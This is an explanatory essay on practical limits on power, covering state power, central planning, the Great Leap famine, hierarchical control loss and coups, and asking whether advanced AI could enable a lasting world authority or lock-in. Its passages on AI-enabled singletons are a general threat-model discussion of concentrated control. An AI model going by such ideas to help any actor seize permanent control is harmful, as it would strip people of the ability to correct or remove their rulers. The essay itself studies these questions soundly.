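# Practical limits on power, and the case for and against centralised control of the future

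## What power is and what would count as a limit on it

A practical limit on power is a bound on what a ruler, a state or any other holder of power can achieve without unacceptable sacrifice. Unlike a legal or moral limit, it holds whether or not the holder respects it. For example, a king who ignores a law against reading his subjects' letters may still have too few clerks to open them. Historians and sociologists study such limits to explain why empires stopped growing where they did and why tyrannies ended. Some philosophers who write about the very long-term future expect that a single authority may one day govern the whole world, conceivably for millions of years. They disagree about whether that would be a rescue or a disaster, and much of the disagreement depends on whether the obstacles that held back earlier rulers would also hold back that authority.

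Most obstacles to power are mundane. Rulers need to know what is happening, and they need officials who carry out orders and a population that tolerates them. They have to move messages and soldiers over long distances past rivals who are doing the same, and eventually they die. Technology may have loosened some of these constraints but not others. It is hard to say which without first distinguishing the several abilities that the word "power" covers, because they don't rise and fall together.

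### Power over people and power over nature

Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". On this definition, amounts of power can be compared, but only roughly. Someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few. But Russell saw no way to tell which of two artists has more power if both want to paint good pictures and get rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich. States can be hard to compare for the same reason, since an empire may be able to burn any city on its borders but unable to count its own taxpayers.

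Russell also separated power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. He wrote mainly about power over people, but he thought the chief cause of change in the modern world was the power over matter that science had brought. Power over matter can become power over people. In the chapter *Leaders and followers* he recalls Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*, whose rulers could place it between the sun and a rebellious province. He thought a union of technicians could do something almost as drastic by cutting off a region that had come to depend on them for light, heat and electricity, and that they would have little need to keep their subjects content. He had already feared in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that dominant groups would use science to promote their own power.

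Under Russell's definition, only intended effects count as power. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. As Michael Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of transformative technology, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a lithium isotope they had taken to be inert turned into tritium. The extra nine megatons were therefore not power in Russell's sense. The designers could release that energy but not direct it, and a civilisation's growing command over matter may well include many effects it can produce but not control.

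### Despotic and infrastructural power

People who complain of an all-powerful state can mean either of two kinds of power, which the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of things a state's rulers can do without having to bargain with the rest of society through any regular channel. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory.

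The Chinese emperor had enormous despotic power. As the Son of Heaven, he "owned" all of China and could do as he wished with anybody in it. Mann compares such rulers to a Red Queen who can have anyone nearby beheaded on command. People out of her sight were fairly safe. The leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot kill their opponents or seize property on a whim, and voters can dismiss them. Yet their state can enforce its will within a day almost anywhere in its domains. It stores information on everyone, and it taxes income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. Mann crosses the two kinds of power to get four simplified types of state.

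| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| Strong despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union come near it |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run with writing, coinage, standard weights and better roads and ships, and it grew sharply with the Industrial Revolution. Despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend that Mann can find. Non-despotic states existed in Mesopotamia in the late fourth millennium BC, in Phoenicia and Greece, and among medieval city-republics. Rulers' decisions therefore reach further than they used to, but there is little evidence that rulers have become steadily freer to decide as they like.

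Part of the reason is that states cannot keep their techniques to themselves. Writing in Mesopotamia began with scribes in temple storehouses, who recorded property and debts, and for a long time it supported despotic empires. By about 1000 BC the alphabet had made writing much simpler, and those who made the most use of it were traders, village priests and loose federations of small states, whose power came to rival that of the empires.

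Still, even if a state's current leaders don't abuse its reach into society, later ones could. Mann expected greater infrastructural power to make despotism over individuals and marginal minorities more likely, and *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. It is less clear whether a state can have both kinds of power in full. Mann suspected that despotism somewhat reduced the reach of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

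### Reach, depth and duration

Mann's distinction concerns how rulers make decisions and how well they can carry them out. The extent of their power is a separate matter, with three dimensions: how many people and how much territory it covers, how much of those people's lives it governs, and how long it lasts.

As the reach of power grows, its depth tends to shrink. Dissident Voice's *The Social Anatomy and Dynamics of Power* (2022), a popular essay, gives three reasons: more subjects are harder to supervise, they require a more elaborate chain of command, and their attitudes to the ruler vary more widely. This is armchair reasoning, but Mann's history fits it well. He describes two ranges of military control. Soldiers can run everyday life only near their own lines of communication and where there is a rich surplus to live on, so this control is limited to pockets and roads. Over a far larger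 area, they can extract tribute, ritual submission and a promise not to rebel, because people there know a punitive expedition might come. Most of the territory that maps show as part of an ancient empire was under this second kind of control.

A state's power could be shallow even close to home. Mann estimates that the strongest European state in the twelfth century took less than 2% of what its economy produced and called up perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days. Most Europeans could live with hardly any contact with the state. A modern state governs far more people far more closely, so the trade-off between reach and depth shifts with technology, though nothing in this history suggests that it disappears.

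Great reach and depth do not guarantee that power will last. Mann wrote in 1984 that the Soviet Union could control its provincial agents in a way that had been impossible for any earlier state, but the Soviet Union dissolved seven years later.

### What can stop a ruler

Some limits on power are physically absolute, so no amount of money or obedience can overcome them. For instance, no signal can travel faster than light. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what could finally stop an institution that already dominated everyone on Earth, and identifies very few limits of this kind. The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable resources will eventually run out, and some event might disrupt the whole universe, although standard cosmology predicts none. The paper also lists alien civilisations, but these would be opponents, not a law of physics.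 Physical limits like these are real, but so remote that we can learn almost nothing from them about the next thousand years.

Limits of cost are much closer to ordinary politics. Mann estimates that, in the Near Eastern empires up to Alexander the Great, an army could march at most 60 to 75 miles without outside support. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles, and the range stayed there until the eighteenth century, when European farming became productive enough to feed wider operations. Physics didn't prevent an army from going farther, but doing so meant another phase of campaigning or, far more often, negotiating with local allies for supplies, and a ruler who negotiated ended up governing through those allies. A limit of cost moves when people get richer or better equipped, and it can also move just because a ruler cares more about the goal.

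Resistance from rival states, the ruler's own officials or the population also limits power. Unlike distance or hunger, opponents adapt. A better road helps the ruler move troops, but it also helps rebels send letters. Whether resistance has become a weaker limit therefore depends on what everyone else has gained, as well as on how much the ruler's tools have improved. Forethought rates the difficulty of reaching agreement with other actors as a significantly larger potential obstacle to building a very long-lasting institution than the economic expense.

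Resistance is also hard to measure. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) points out that power can keep grievances from being heard, for example through censorship or rigged procedures. When people acquiesce, an observer who looks only for conflict cannot tell genuine consensus from consensus that power has produced. (This point is part of Lukes's "three-dimensional view" of power, whose dimensions are not reach, depth and duration.) A lack of open resistance might therefore mean that a ruler has stayed well inside the limit or has pushed it back.

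Any limit can also be near or distant. A near limit binds at or just beyond the power that somebody holds today, while a distant one would bind only after power had grown many times over. The absolute limits are mostly distant, but limits from cost and resistance can be either, depending on the case.

### Singletons and lock-in

The power with the greatest reach would be a singleton, which Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, it could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else.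 A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Centralised control is a narrower idea because it requires one decision-maker, whether a person, a state, an institution or an AI system, that can settle the main questions for everyone. The self-enforcing moral code has no such decision-maker. The definition of a singleton also doesn't specify how deeply it governs. Bostrom imagines one that maintains a few background conditions, such as security, and that its inhabitants hardly notice from day to day. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable.

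That kind of permanence is called lock-in, which means that some feature of the world, such as its rulers or its values, will very probably persist for a very long time. Forethought, which thinks advanced AI would make lock-in feasible, defines this probability using an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't foresee things like the weather. A feature is stable if this observer would give it a very high chance of lasting. Lock-in happens when serious uncertainty about a feature's long-run outcome shrinks to a much smaller set of possibilities. Human extinction would count. So would colonists scattering so widely through space that nobody could ever coordinate them again, so lock-in doesn't require a singleton.

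In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Forethought objects that this definition needs to specify who would be making the change. A society of beings designed to dislike a certain reform, for example, could carry it out tomorrow but never would. A definition based on probability handles this case easily, but Forethought admits that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument.

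### Why it matters how far away the limits are

If the practical limits on power are tight, a world authority could neither protect everyone nor enslave everyone for long, because it would miss things, its officials would cut corners, and it would lose control of distant regions. If the limits are loose, it could do either. Evidence that they are loose therefore supports both those who want a world authority to guard against technologies that could let a few people wreck civilisation and those who fear that it would become a tyranny nobody could remove.

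The power to protect and the power to oppress don't have exactly the same limits, though. A secret police can miss one dissident in a hundred and still rule the country, but an authority that misses one in a hundred of the people building a civilisation-ending weapon has failed. Practical limits might therefore prevent this kind of protection well before they prevent oppression, which would be the worst combination. Sometimes protection is easier than oppression, because the protector has only one thing to guard. Nielsen notes that amateurs are kept from building a nuclear bomb mainly by the supply of fissile material, and the nuclear countries have kept that fairly well under control without governing anybody's daily life.

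The power to destroy, the power to prevent and the power to persist may each have different limits, so the question of whether power is limited has no single answer. The power to destroy has grown fastest. In Nielsen's judgement, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, and by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors. Prevention is slower and more expensive. Anyone can afford a match, but the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. An actor that can destroy a government may also be unable to replace it. Mann gives the example of the British expedition to the Falklands in 1982, which could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have done so again, but could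 not give the islands a political future.

A regime with no rivals left may not need much of the other kinds of power to persist. Forethought is most confident that institutions could last millions of years on Earth, because they could do so even if they stagnated completely. Rulers willing to give up economic growth and new technology would find it easier to keep their values from changing. Such a regime might far outlast today's nuclear powers while being less capable than them in almost every other way.

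## Knowledge: how much a central authority can know and compute

Economists have argued for about a century over how much a central authority can know. The argument, called the socialist calculation debate, began over whether a state that owned every mine, mill and railway could run them sensibly, and most of it has been about factories. Anyone who wants to direct a large society from one place faces the same difficulties. They have to find out what people want and can do, combine the answers, and work out which orders to give.

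### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The debate began three years after the Russian Revolution, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not work out what anything cost. He granted that planners might know exactly which goods people needed most, and that people could still trade those goods among themselves. If everyone received coupons for drink, tobacco and the cinema, beer drinkers would trade with teetotallers and a rate of exchange would soon emerge. But the state would own all the steel, coal and machine tools, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Mises thought that without those prices, planners could not tell a cheap method of production from a wasteful one.

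Mises gave the example of a railway. A new line makes it cheaper to move some goods, but building it uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Comparing the saving with the expense requires a common unit, and he knew of none except money. A socialist state could still decide by edict whether to build the line, but it would be guessing. He conceded that a society in which nothing ever changed could do without the calculation, and that habits left over from the market might delay the worst effects for a while. He did not accept the state-owned firms of his own day as counterexamples, because they bought their supplies at market prices and copied their private competitors.

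Even if planners need prices for machines and steel, those prices may not have to come from private owners. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, searched two of Mises's main works on socialism for an argument that only private property can produce such prices, and found only assertions. In Denis's view, calculation requires separate parties who control and trade goods, and publicly owned firms could be such parties.

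In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for every input, starting from arbitrary figures. Managers of state enterprises would take those prices as given, choose the cheapest methods, and expand output until an extra unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat. Lange expected this process to reach the prices at which supply matched demand, although he later admitted that he had only assumed it would converge. He also suggested that the board put up a statue of Mises for having made socialists face the problem. According to Denis, most economists had concluded by 1948 that the socialists had won the debate.

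Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger ally, thought that planning was logically possible but that no human institution could manage it well. Some of his objections to Lange were about motives, because the managers would have reasons to cheat and someone would have to check their calculations. His best-known objection is about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) complained that economists treat wants, resources and methods as "data" when nobody has ever been given them. People have only scraps of this knowledge, many of them contradictory. A shipper knows which tramp steamer will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle. To report such things to a central office, a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The figures would also arrive too late for anyone to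 fill the steamer.

Prices avoid this problem by conveying very little information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive. Thousands of people who have no idea why then use less of it or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Lange's board could in principle adjust its prices in the same direction, but it would do so more slowly and only for the categories of goods on its list.

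Hayek later went further. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. Much of what people know is a skill at noticing opportunities, which they could not describe to a government agency and can use only once prices indicate where to look. On this view, there is no complete stock of knowledge for a planner to collect.

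Hayek admitted that it is hard to test how well competition discovers facts. Competition is only useful when nobody already knows the facts it is meant to discover, so nobody can say how many the market missed. Researchers are left with rough comparisons between whole societies. The Soviet Union's economic failure is the obvious example, and Austrian economists claimed vindication after 1990. But Soviet planners also had poor computers and frightened subordinates, so the failure doesn't show how much harm came from these problems and how much from the lack of competition.

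### Eliciting, combining and computing

Lange and Hayek were partly arguing about different problems, because a planner has three jobs, each of which can fail separately. The planner has to elicit information, either by getting it from the people who hold it or by putting them in a situation where they form it. The planner then has to combine that information into a usable form and compute from it what everyone should do.

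In a 1967 essay, Lange declared the old dispute over. He wrote that a planner could put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second", and he saw the market as a slow computing device from before the age of electronics, though he added that some problems might be too big for any machine. Even a perfect machine would have needed someone to supply the data for the equations, which was most of the work in practice. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) repeats the complaint of a researcher on Soviet planning that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling.

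### What it takes to compute a plan

Soviet mathematicians made real progress on the computing. Leonid Kantorovich recalled in his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, that in 1938 the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked him how to distribute raw materials to get the most from its machines. He saw that this was an instance of a general problem, now called linear programming, of finding the largest value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. He published his method in 1939 in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, which also dealt with arable land and freight.

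A toy case shows how it works. A furniture works makes $x$ tables and $y$ cabinets, and the planners count a table as worth 3 and a cabinet as worth 5. A table takes one sheet of plywood and one hour on a machine, while a cabinet takes two sheets and one hour. The works has 100 sheets and 70 hours. The problem is then to maximise

$$3x + 5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + 2y \le 100, \quad x + y \le 70, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

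The best plan is 40 tables and 30 cabinets, worth 270. With one more sheet of plywood, the factory could make 39 tables and 31 cabinets, worth 272, so the extra sheet is worth 2. The same reasoning makes an extra machine hour worth 1. Economists call these figures shadow prices. They are a serious answer to Mises because they put prices on production goods without anyone buying or selling them. However, they depend entirely on the inputs. If the manager lies about the plywood, or if nobody values a cabinet at 5, the prices will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

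The method also has to cope with a whole country. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how the labour grows. With $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the best guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the constraints increase along with the number of quantities in the plan, $n$, the time needed to compute it grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet economy of 1983 had some 12 million distinct products, and Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand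 locations, the plan would have 12 billion quantities and take the same computer about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

Most of the obvious ways to reduce the computation that central planning requires help little. Accepting a less exact plan saves little because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Lange proposed that planners set prices and let firms decide what to produce, but computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan. Many industries also have fixed costs (a flight to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same whether it is full or empty), which puts them outside linear programming, in a class of problems with no efficient general method. Planners could divide the economy into parts and optimise each one separately, but Shalizi points out that those parts would closely resemble firms.

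But his thousand years is an upper bound for hard cases rather than a forecast. Methods have improved so much that, by the mathematician Martin Grötschel's estimate, a benchmark production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Good algorithms can also exploit the fact that most products need only a few others as direct inputs, and a plan that only gets every factory its supplies is easier to find than the best possible plan. In *Information and Economics*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1996) argued that modern information technology makes an efficient planned economy possible. A state that could spread the work over a large data centre would also have far more computing power than Shalizi's desktop.

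How close a planner comes to the computational limit depends on how detailed the plan is. A coarse plan is well within the limit, and a thousandfold increase in detail would be feasible with enough time and money. But if distinguishing goods by date, quality and place multiplied their number by a million, the computation would grow by a factor of $10^{21}$ and take Shalizi's one-second machine some 30 trillion years.

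A planner also has to decide how much goods are worth relative to each other, such as how many towels a lab coat is worth in each town, and faster computers would not settle that. Shalizi doubts that any planner has real preferences about billions of such trade-offs. A dictator would not have them either, and would have to hand the choices to officials. Voters could choose between summaries of plans, but whoever filled in the details would make many of the important decisions.

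### Simplifying a society in order to see it

Rulers who can't absorb all this detail can get rid of some of it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how states rearrange the societies they govern to make them easier for officials to understand. He called the result legibility. Permanent surnames, standard weights, land registers and straight streets let an official who has never visited a place tax it, conscript from it or find an address in it. Without them, states would lack much of the infrastructural power that Mann described.

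Scott's main example is the forestry that Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they ignored everything else in it. They soon began planting rows of spruce of the same age and clearing away the undergrowth. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did badly because the foresters had removed much of what had kept the soil fertile. Nobody noticed the problem for nearly a century, since a spruce takes about eighty years to mature.

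People also change their behaviour in response to what officials measure. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let officials judge a building's size without going inside. Scott recounts that peasants responded by building darker houses with fewer openings, and lived in bad air for generations. The tax collector's figures remained accurate, but they became a steadily worse measure of how well off people were.

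Scott's villagers and foresters, like Hayek's shipper, know things from practice that nobody has written down. But Scott didn't share Hayek's confidence in the market, because he thought large companies also erase local differences when they find it profitable. He also thought simplification could be useful. A land register is one example, and a ruler who only wants timber or taxes may get them for decades by simplifying. In Scott's account, the great disasters came when an authoritarian state with boundless faith in its own plans forced a simplified scheme on people too weak to resist it.

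### The harvest of 1958

China's Great Leap Forward was a disaster of this kind. Mao Zedong launched the campaign in 1958 to merge the country's farms into giant communes and industrialise within a few years. Party secretaries competed to announce record harvests. One report that September put the yield of a plot in Guangxi at about 130,000 *jin* of rice per *mu*, or nearly 1,000 tonnes per hectare, several hundred times the normal figure. Local officials had uprooted ripening rice from many fields and crammed it into one.

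Late in 1958, the leadership added up such claims and announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly double the previous year's. It lowered the number to 250 million the following summer, and Chinese statisticians later settled on about 200 million. But the government had already acted on the first figure. It had moved farm workers to steel furnaces and dams, and the area sown with grain fell by about 9% in 1959. That year's harvest was only about 170 million tonnes. The state took roughly 67 million tonnes of it, about two fifths, compared with a quarter in 1957, and exported some 4 million. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) cites estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths in the countryside.

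Individual officials had reason to lie. A county secretary who reported an average harvest when a neighbour claimed a miraculous one looked incompetent, or even like an enemy of the campaign. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the exaggerations in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him, and a purge of supposed rightists followed. After that, fewer people were willing to say that the granaries were empty. Even an honest report might not have helped, because a ruler who expects lies may disbelieve a true report of hunger. Peasants do hide grain from collectors, and Mao had already taken reports of shortage as a sign that they were doing so.

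False reports may not account for the whole famine. Meng, Qian and Yared found that the countryside on average kept enough food to avoid a famine on that scale, and that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the pattern in normal years. They argue that this happened because the government fixed its quotas in advance, took a larger share from regions where it expected more food, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short. So even with honest officials, the government would have responded too slowly. The famine involved both the stale information that worried Hayek and the lying to planners that Shalizi says mathematics offers no good way to deal with, and it's hard to separate their effects.

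### Whether AI lifts the limit

Some of what went wrong in 1958 is now much easier to prevent. A government can use satellites to estimate a harvest without relying on the county secretary's report, and it can follow electricity use, freight and payments day by day. Machine-learning systems can combine these records on a scale that no ministry of clerks could match. Where the facts are physical and the ruler knows what to look for, better sensors can bypass frightened officials when the data is collected. But someone still has to tell the ruler what the sensors found, and may be afraid to report it accurately.

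People's wants and skills are harder to observe. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper defending markets and democracy for the far future, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib accept that computers can aggregate information without a market. They think the weak point of planning by AI is getting the information from people in the first place, and they don't see how even advanced AI could replace the market in doing this. Workers and consumers can't put much of what they know into words, and they reveal it by choosing among real products at real prices. On the stronger reading of Hayek, the information doesn't exist until they choose.

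Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, write that to manage without markets, a planner would need a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person and perhaps a probe in every brain. They have a stake in the argument, since they want to build AI tools that keep such knowledge in individual hands. But even total surveillance would record only what people do in their actual circumstances, not what they would have bought from a shop that nobody was allowed to open.

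This argument is probably stronger for consumers than for producers. A central authority could keep a market for consumer goods by running shops with prices and watching what sells, as both Mises and Lange accepted. It would lose some control by having to follow customers' choices, but not much. On the producer's side, Hayek's limit depends on the fact that skills are held by separate people and can't be transferred between them. If AI systems did most of the work, machines owned by the authority would hold much of the practical knowledge of production, and it could copy what one machine had learned to all the others. Neither possibility refutes Goldstein and Salib, because the authority would still need some way to find out which untried products and methods were worth trying, and a single planner may be reluctant to fund experiments that could show it was wrong.

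Goldstein and Salib also argue from economic theory that even an AI planner with all the information couldn't improve on a market free of market failures without making someone worse off. But market failures such as pollution and monopoly are common. So are the fixed costs that Shalizi mentions, which undermine both this result and the planner's algorithm. A well-informed planner could therefore beat a real market in some industries, though it might still do worse in most.

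An authoritarian government has a further problem, because its censorship distorts what its AI systems learn. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language models on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets of models associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with different adjectives, and the differences carried over when the researchers used the models to classify news headlines. A regime may be happy with this distortion, since it is in the direction the censors wanted.

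Yang has also tested whether repression makes AI less useful to the regime. His working paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, describes a "digital dictator's dilemma" in which people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the data available for training AI to recognise dissent contains less and less of it. He trained AI systems to censor, using data from China, and found that their accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. It fell further in times of crisis, when people suddenly spoke more openly and a government would most want to understand them. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix this. Text from freer societies did help, so a repressive state can partly make up for what its own people no longer write. A world government could not do this, because there would be no freer societies outside its rule.

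Yang's experiments cover one narrow task, and they don't show that the loss is large enough to endanger anyone's rule. A state can also collect data that people find hard to falsify, such as their movements and purchases. But the experiments do suggest that the mechanism behind the false harvest reports could survive automation, because it removes the frightened county secretary from the chain of reports while still relying on data from frightened citizens.

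### Running an economy and holding power

Almost all of this concerns how well an authority can run things, and it needs to know much less to stay in charge. Drago and Laine concede in a footnote that somebody could take over the world without being able to optimise it, just as many governments rule a territory while mismanaging it badly. Mises had conceded something similar with his railway, since the socialist state could build the line in the wrong place and carry on. Planners in the calculation debate fail on efficiency, but a ruler can be very inefficient and stay in power.

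To stay in power, a government has to feed its soldiers, its police and usually its capital, and it has to notice when people are organising against it. The second task is harder when subjects hide their opinions, but neither requires detailed economic knowledge, such as how many lab coats Smolensk needs. A ruler can also ban private trade or travel instead of learning what people would do with them, as a manager would have to. Scott's simplifications work best for a ruler with a few crude aims, such as staying in office.

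An authority that promises prosperity therefore soon reaches the limit of what it can know and compute, and AI may raise that limit considerably without removing it. An authority that only wants to stay in power seems far from the limit, since much poorer information than modern states have has often been enough. In 1959, the Chinese government badly misjudged the size of its harvest but still collected 67 million tonnes of grain from people who were starving. The Communist Party has governed China for the 65 years since the famine ended.

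## Agents: whether those who carry out orders will obey

In 1959, local officials and militiamen collected grain for the Chinese state, often from people they knew. If enough of them had refused, the state would have had no grain. Every ruler depends on others in this way, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a king or a shareholder, needs an agent to act for him, but the agent has his own aims and knows more about his own actions than the principal does. A tax collector can pocket some of the money or go home early, and the king may never find out. A general is more dangerous because he can use the king's army to depose the king.

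### How control leaks away

The economist Oliver Williamson put the milder half of the problem into a formula in 1967, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, retell his argument at length. He defined control as the fraction $\alpha$ of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Suppose that every layer of a hierarchy satisfies the same fraction of what it receives, and that no layer recovers what an earlier one lost. After $k$ layers, the share that survives is $\alpha^k$. With seven layers that each pass on 90% of the intent,

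$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48,$$

so slightly less than half of what the ruler wanted gets done, even though each official in the chain did a fairly good job.

Some of the loss is unintentional. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous sketch, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat. Officials would garble their ruler's orders to some extent even if they shared all his aims, and most have other aims too. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials interpret orders to suit themselves or their departments as they turn them into instructions for the next layer, and that these distortions often accumulate. As a result, much of what junior officials do in a tall hierarchy may have nothing to do with the goals of the people at the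 top. Downs later called this "authority leakage" (Econlib, *Bureaucratic Information Gathering*).

A ruler can remove layers by giving each official more subordinates, but then each subordinate gets less attention. If everyone supervises ten people, seven layers are enough to reach ten million, and if each layer passes on 90% of the ruler's intent, 48% arrives. If everyone supervises five, it takes ten layers, and only 35% arrives at the same rate. Closer supervision would have to raise each layer's rate to about 93% to get back to 48%.

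Large hierarchies can be powerful even when subordinates carry out orders imperfectly. *Long Review*, an essay on the economist Gordon Tullock's book *Economic Hierarchies*, quotes his example of a society of 40 people who each perform ten acts a day. One of them becomes dictator, with three lieutenants who each supervise three people, who each supervise three more. The 27 people at the bottom perform 270 acts a day. If a quarter of the dictator's intent is lost at each of the three steps, about 114 of those acts are what he wanted. That is only 42% of them, but before he took over he controlled only his own ten. He could also drop the bottom layer and leave those 27 people alone. He would then control only about 50 acts, but he could choose the ones that matter most to him, and Tullock thought most dictators do something like this.

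If each official supervises $s$ people and the compliance rate is $\alpha$, an extra layer multiplies the work that serves the ruler by $\alpha s$. With ten subordinates each and 90% compliance, that work grows ninefold. Williamson concluded that control loss limits the size of firms, which have to pay their workers. A firm's wage bill grows tenfold with each layer while its useful output grows ninefold, so at some size another layer costs more than it earns. A ruler who can tax and conscript doesn't need to make a profit, and reaches that point much later, if at all.

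Theorists also disagree about whether this loss of control must limit size even in firms. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that it doesn't if workers can't tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument because they find its assumptions implausible. They claim, based on a computer simulation, that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a perfectly stable environment. But their result depends on how they assume communication decays, and real organisations can inspect, retrain and reorganise.

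How much control leaks between levels of a hierarchy seems to depend on what the superior asks for. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved at work showed almost no consistency between levels. A grain quota demands a result that can be weighed, which may help to explain how Beijing could collect so much in 1959. Orders to treat suspects fairly, or to search every laboratory carefully, are much harder to pass down because the superior mostly cannot see whether anyone has obeyed them. Leakage therefore limits rulers with crude aims less than rulers who want something done well everywhere.

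Rulers can limit this loss of authority in several ways. According to Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson's Econlib article on Tullock, he suggested that they keep to tasks that are easy to supervise, make work routine, inspect without warning, or accept that subordinates will have some freedom. He also thought that some tasks need more coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform them could achieve. Downs recommended duplicate channels that bypass the middle layers, but he warned that an attempt to control one complex organisation tends to produce another, whose inspectors also need supervision.

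A ruler could also let his agents work as they liked and judge them only by results. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, asks why large firms don't run their divisions as if they were separate companies, which would avoid much of the inefficiency of size. He suspects that most chief executives could do it but won't, partly because it would leave them with less to do. A ruler has a stronger reason to refuse, because a provincial governor with his own budget, staff and soldiers may govern very efficiently but is also well placed to rebel.

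### Betrayal from inside

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes two problems that every dictator faces. One is controlling the population. The other is sharing power with the generals, party leaders and traditional elites whose support he needs because he lacks the resources to rule alone. To find out which is more dangerous, Svolik identified the 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. This excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote of a ruling body, or handed over to an heir. He could establish clearly how 303 of the 316 fell.

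| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers were involved, so his figure includes Nikita Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964. Datasets with other definitions have different totals. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites one with 245 coup removals between 1950 and 2024, and another with only about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them coups. Insiders are the main danger in both of Svolik's counts, including the one that leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

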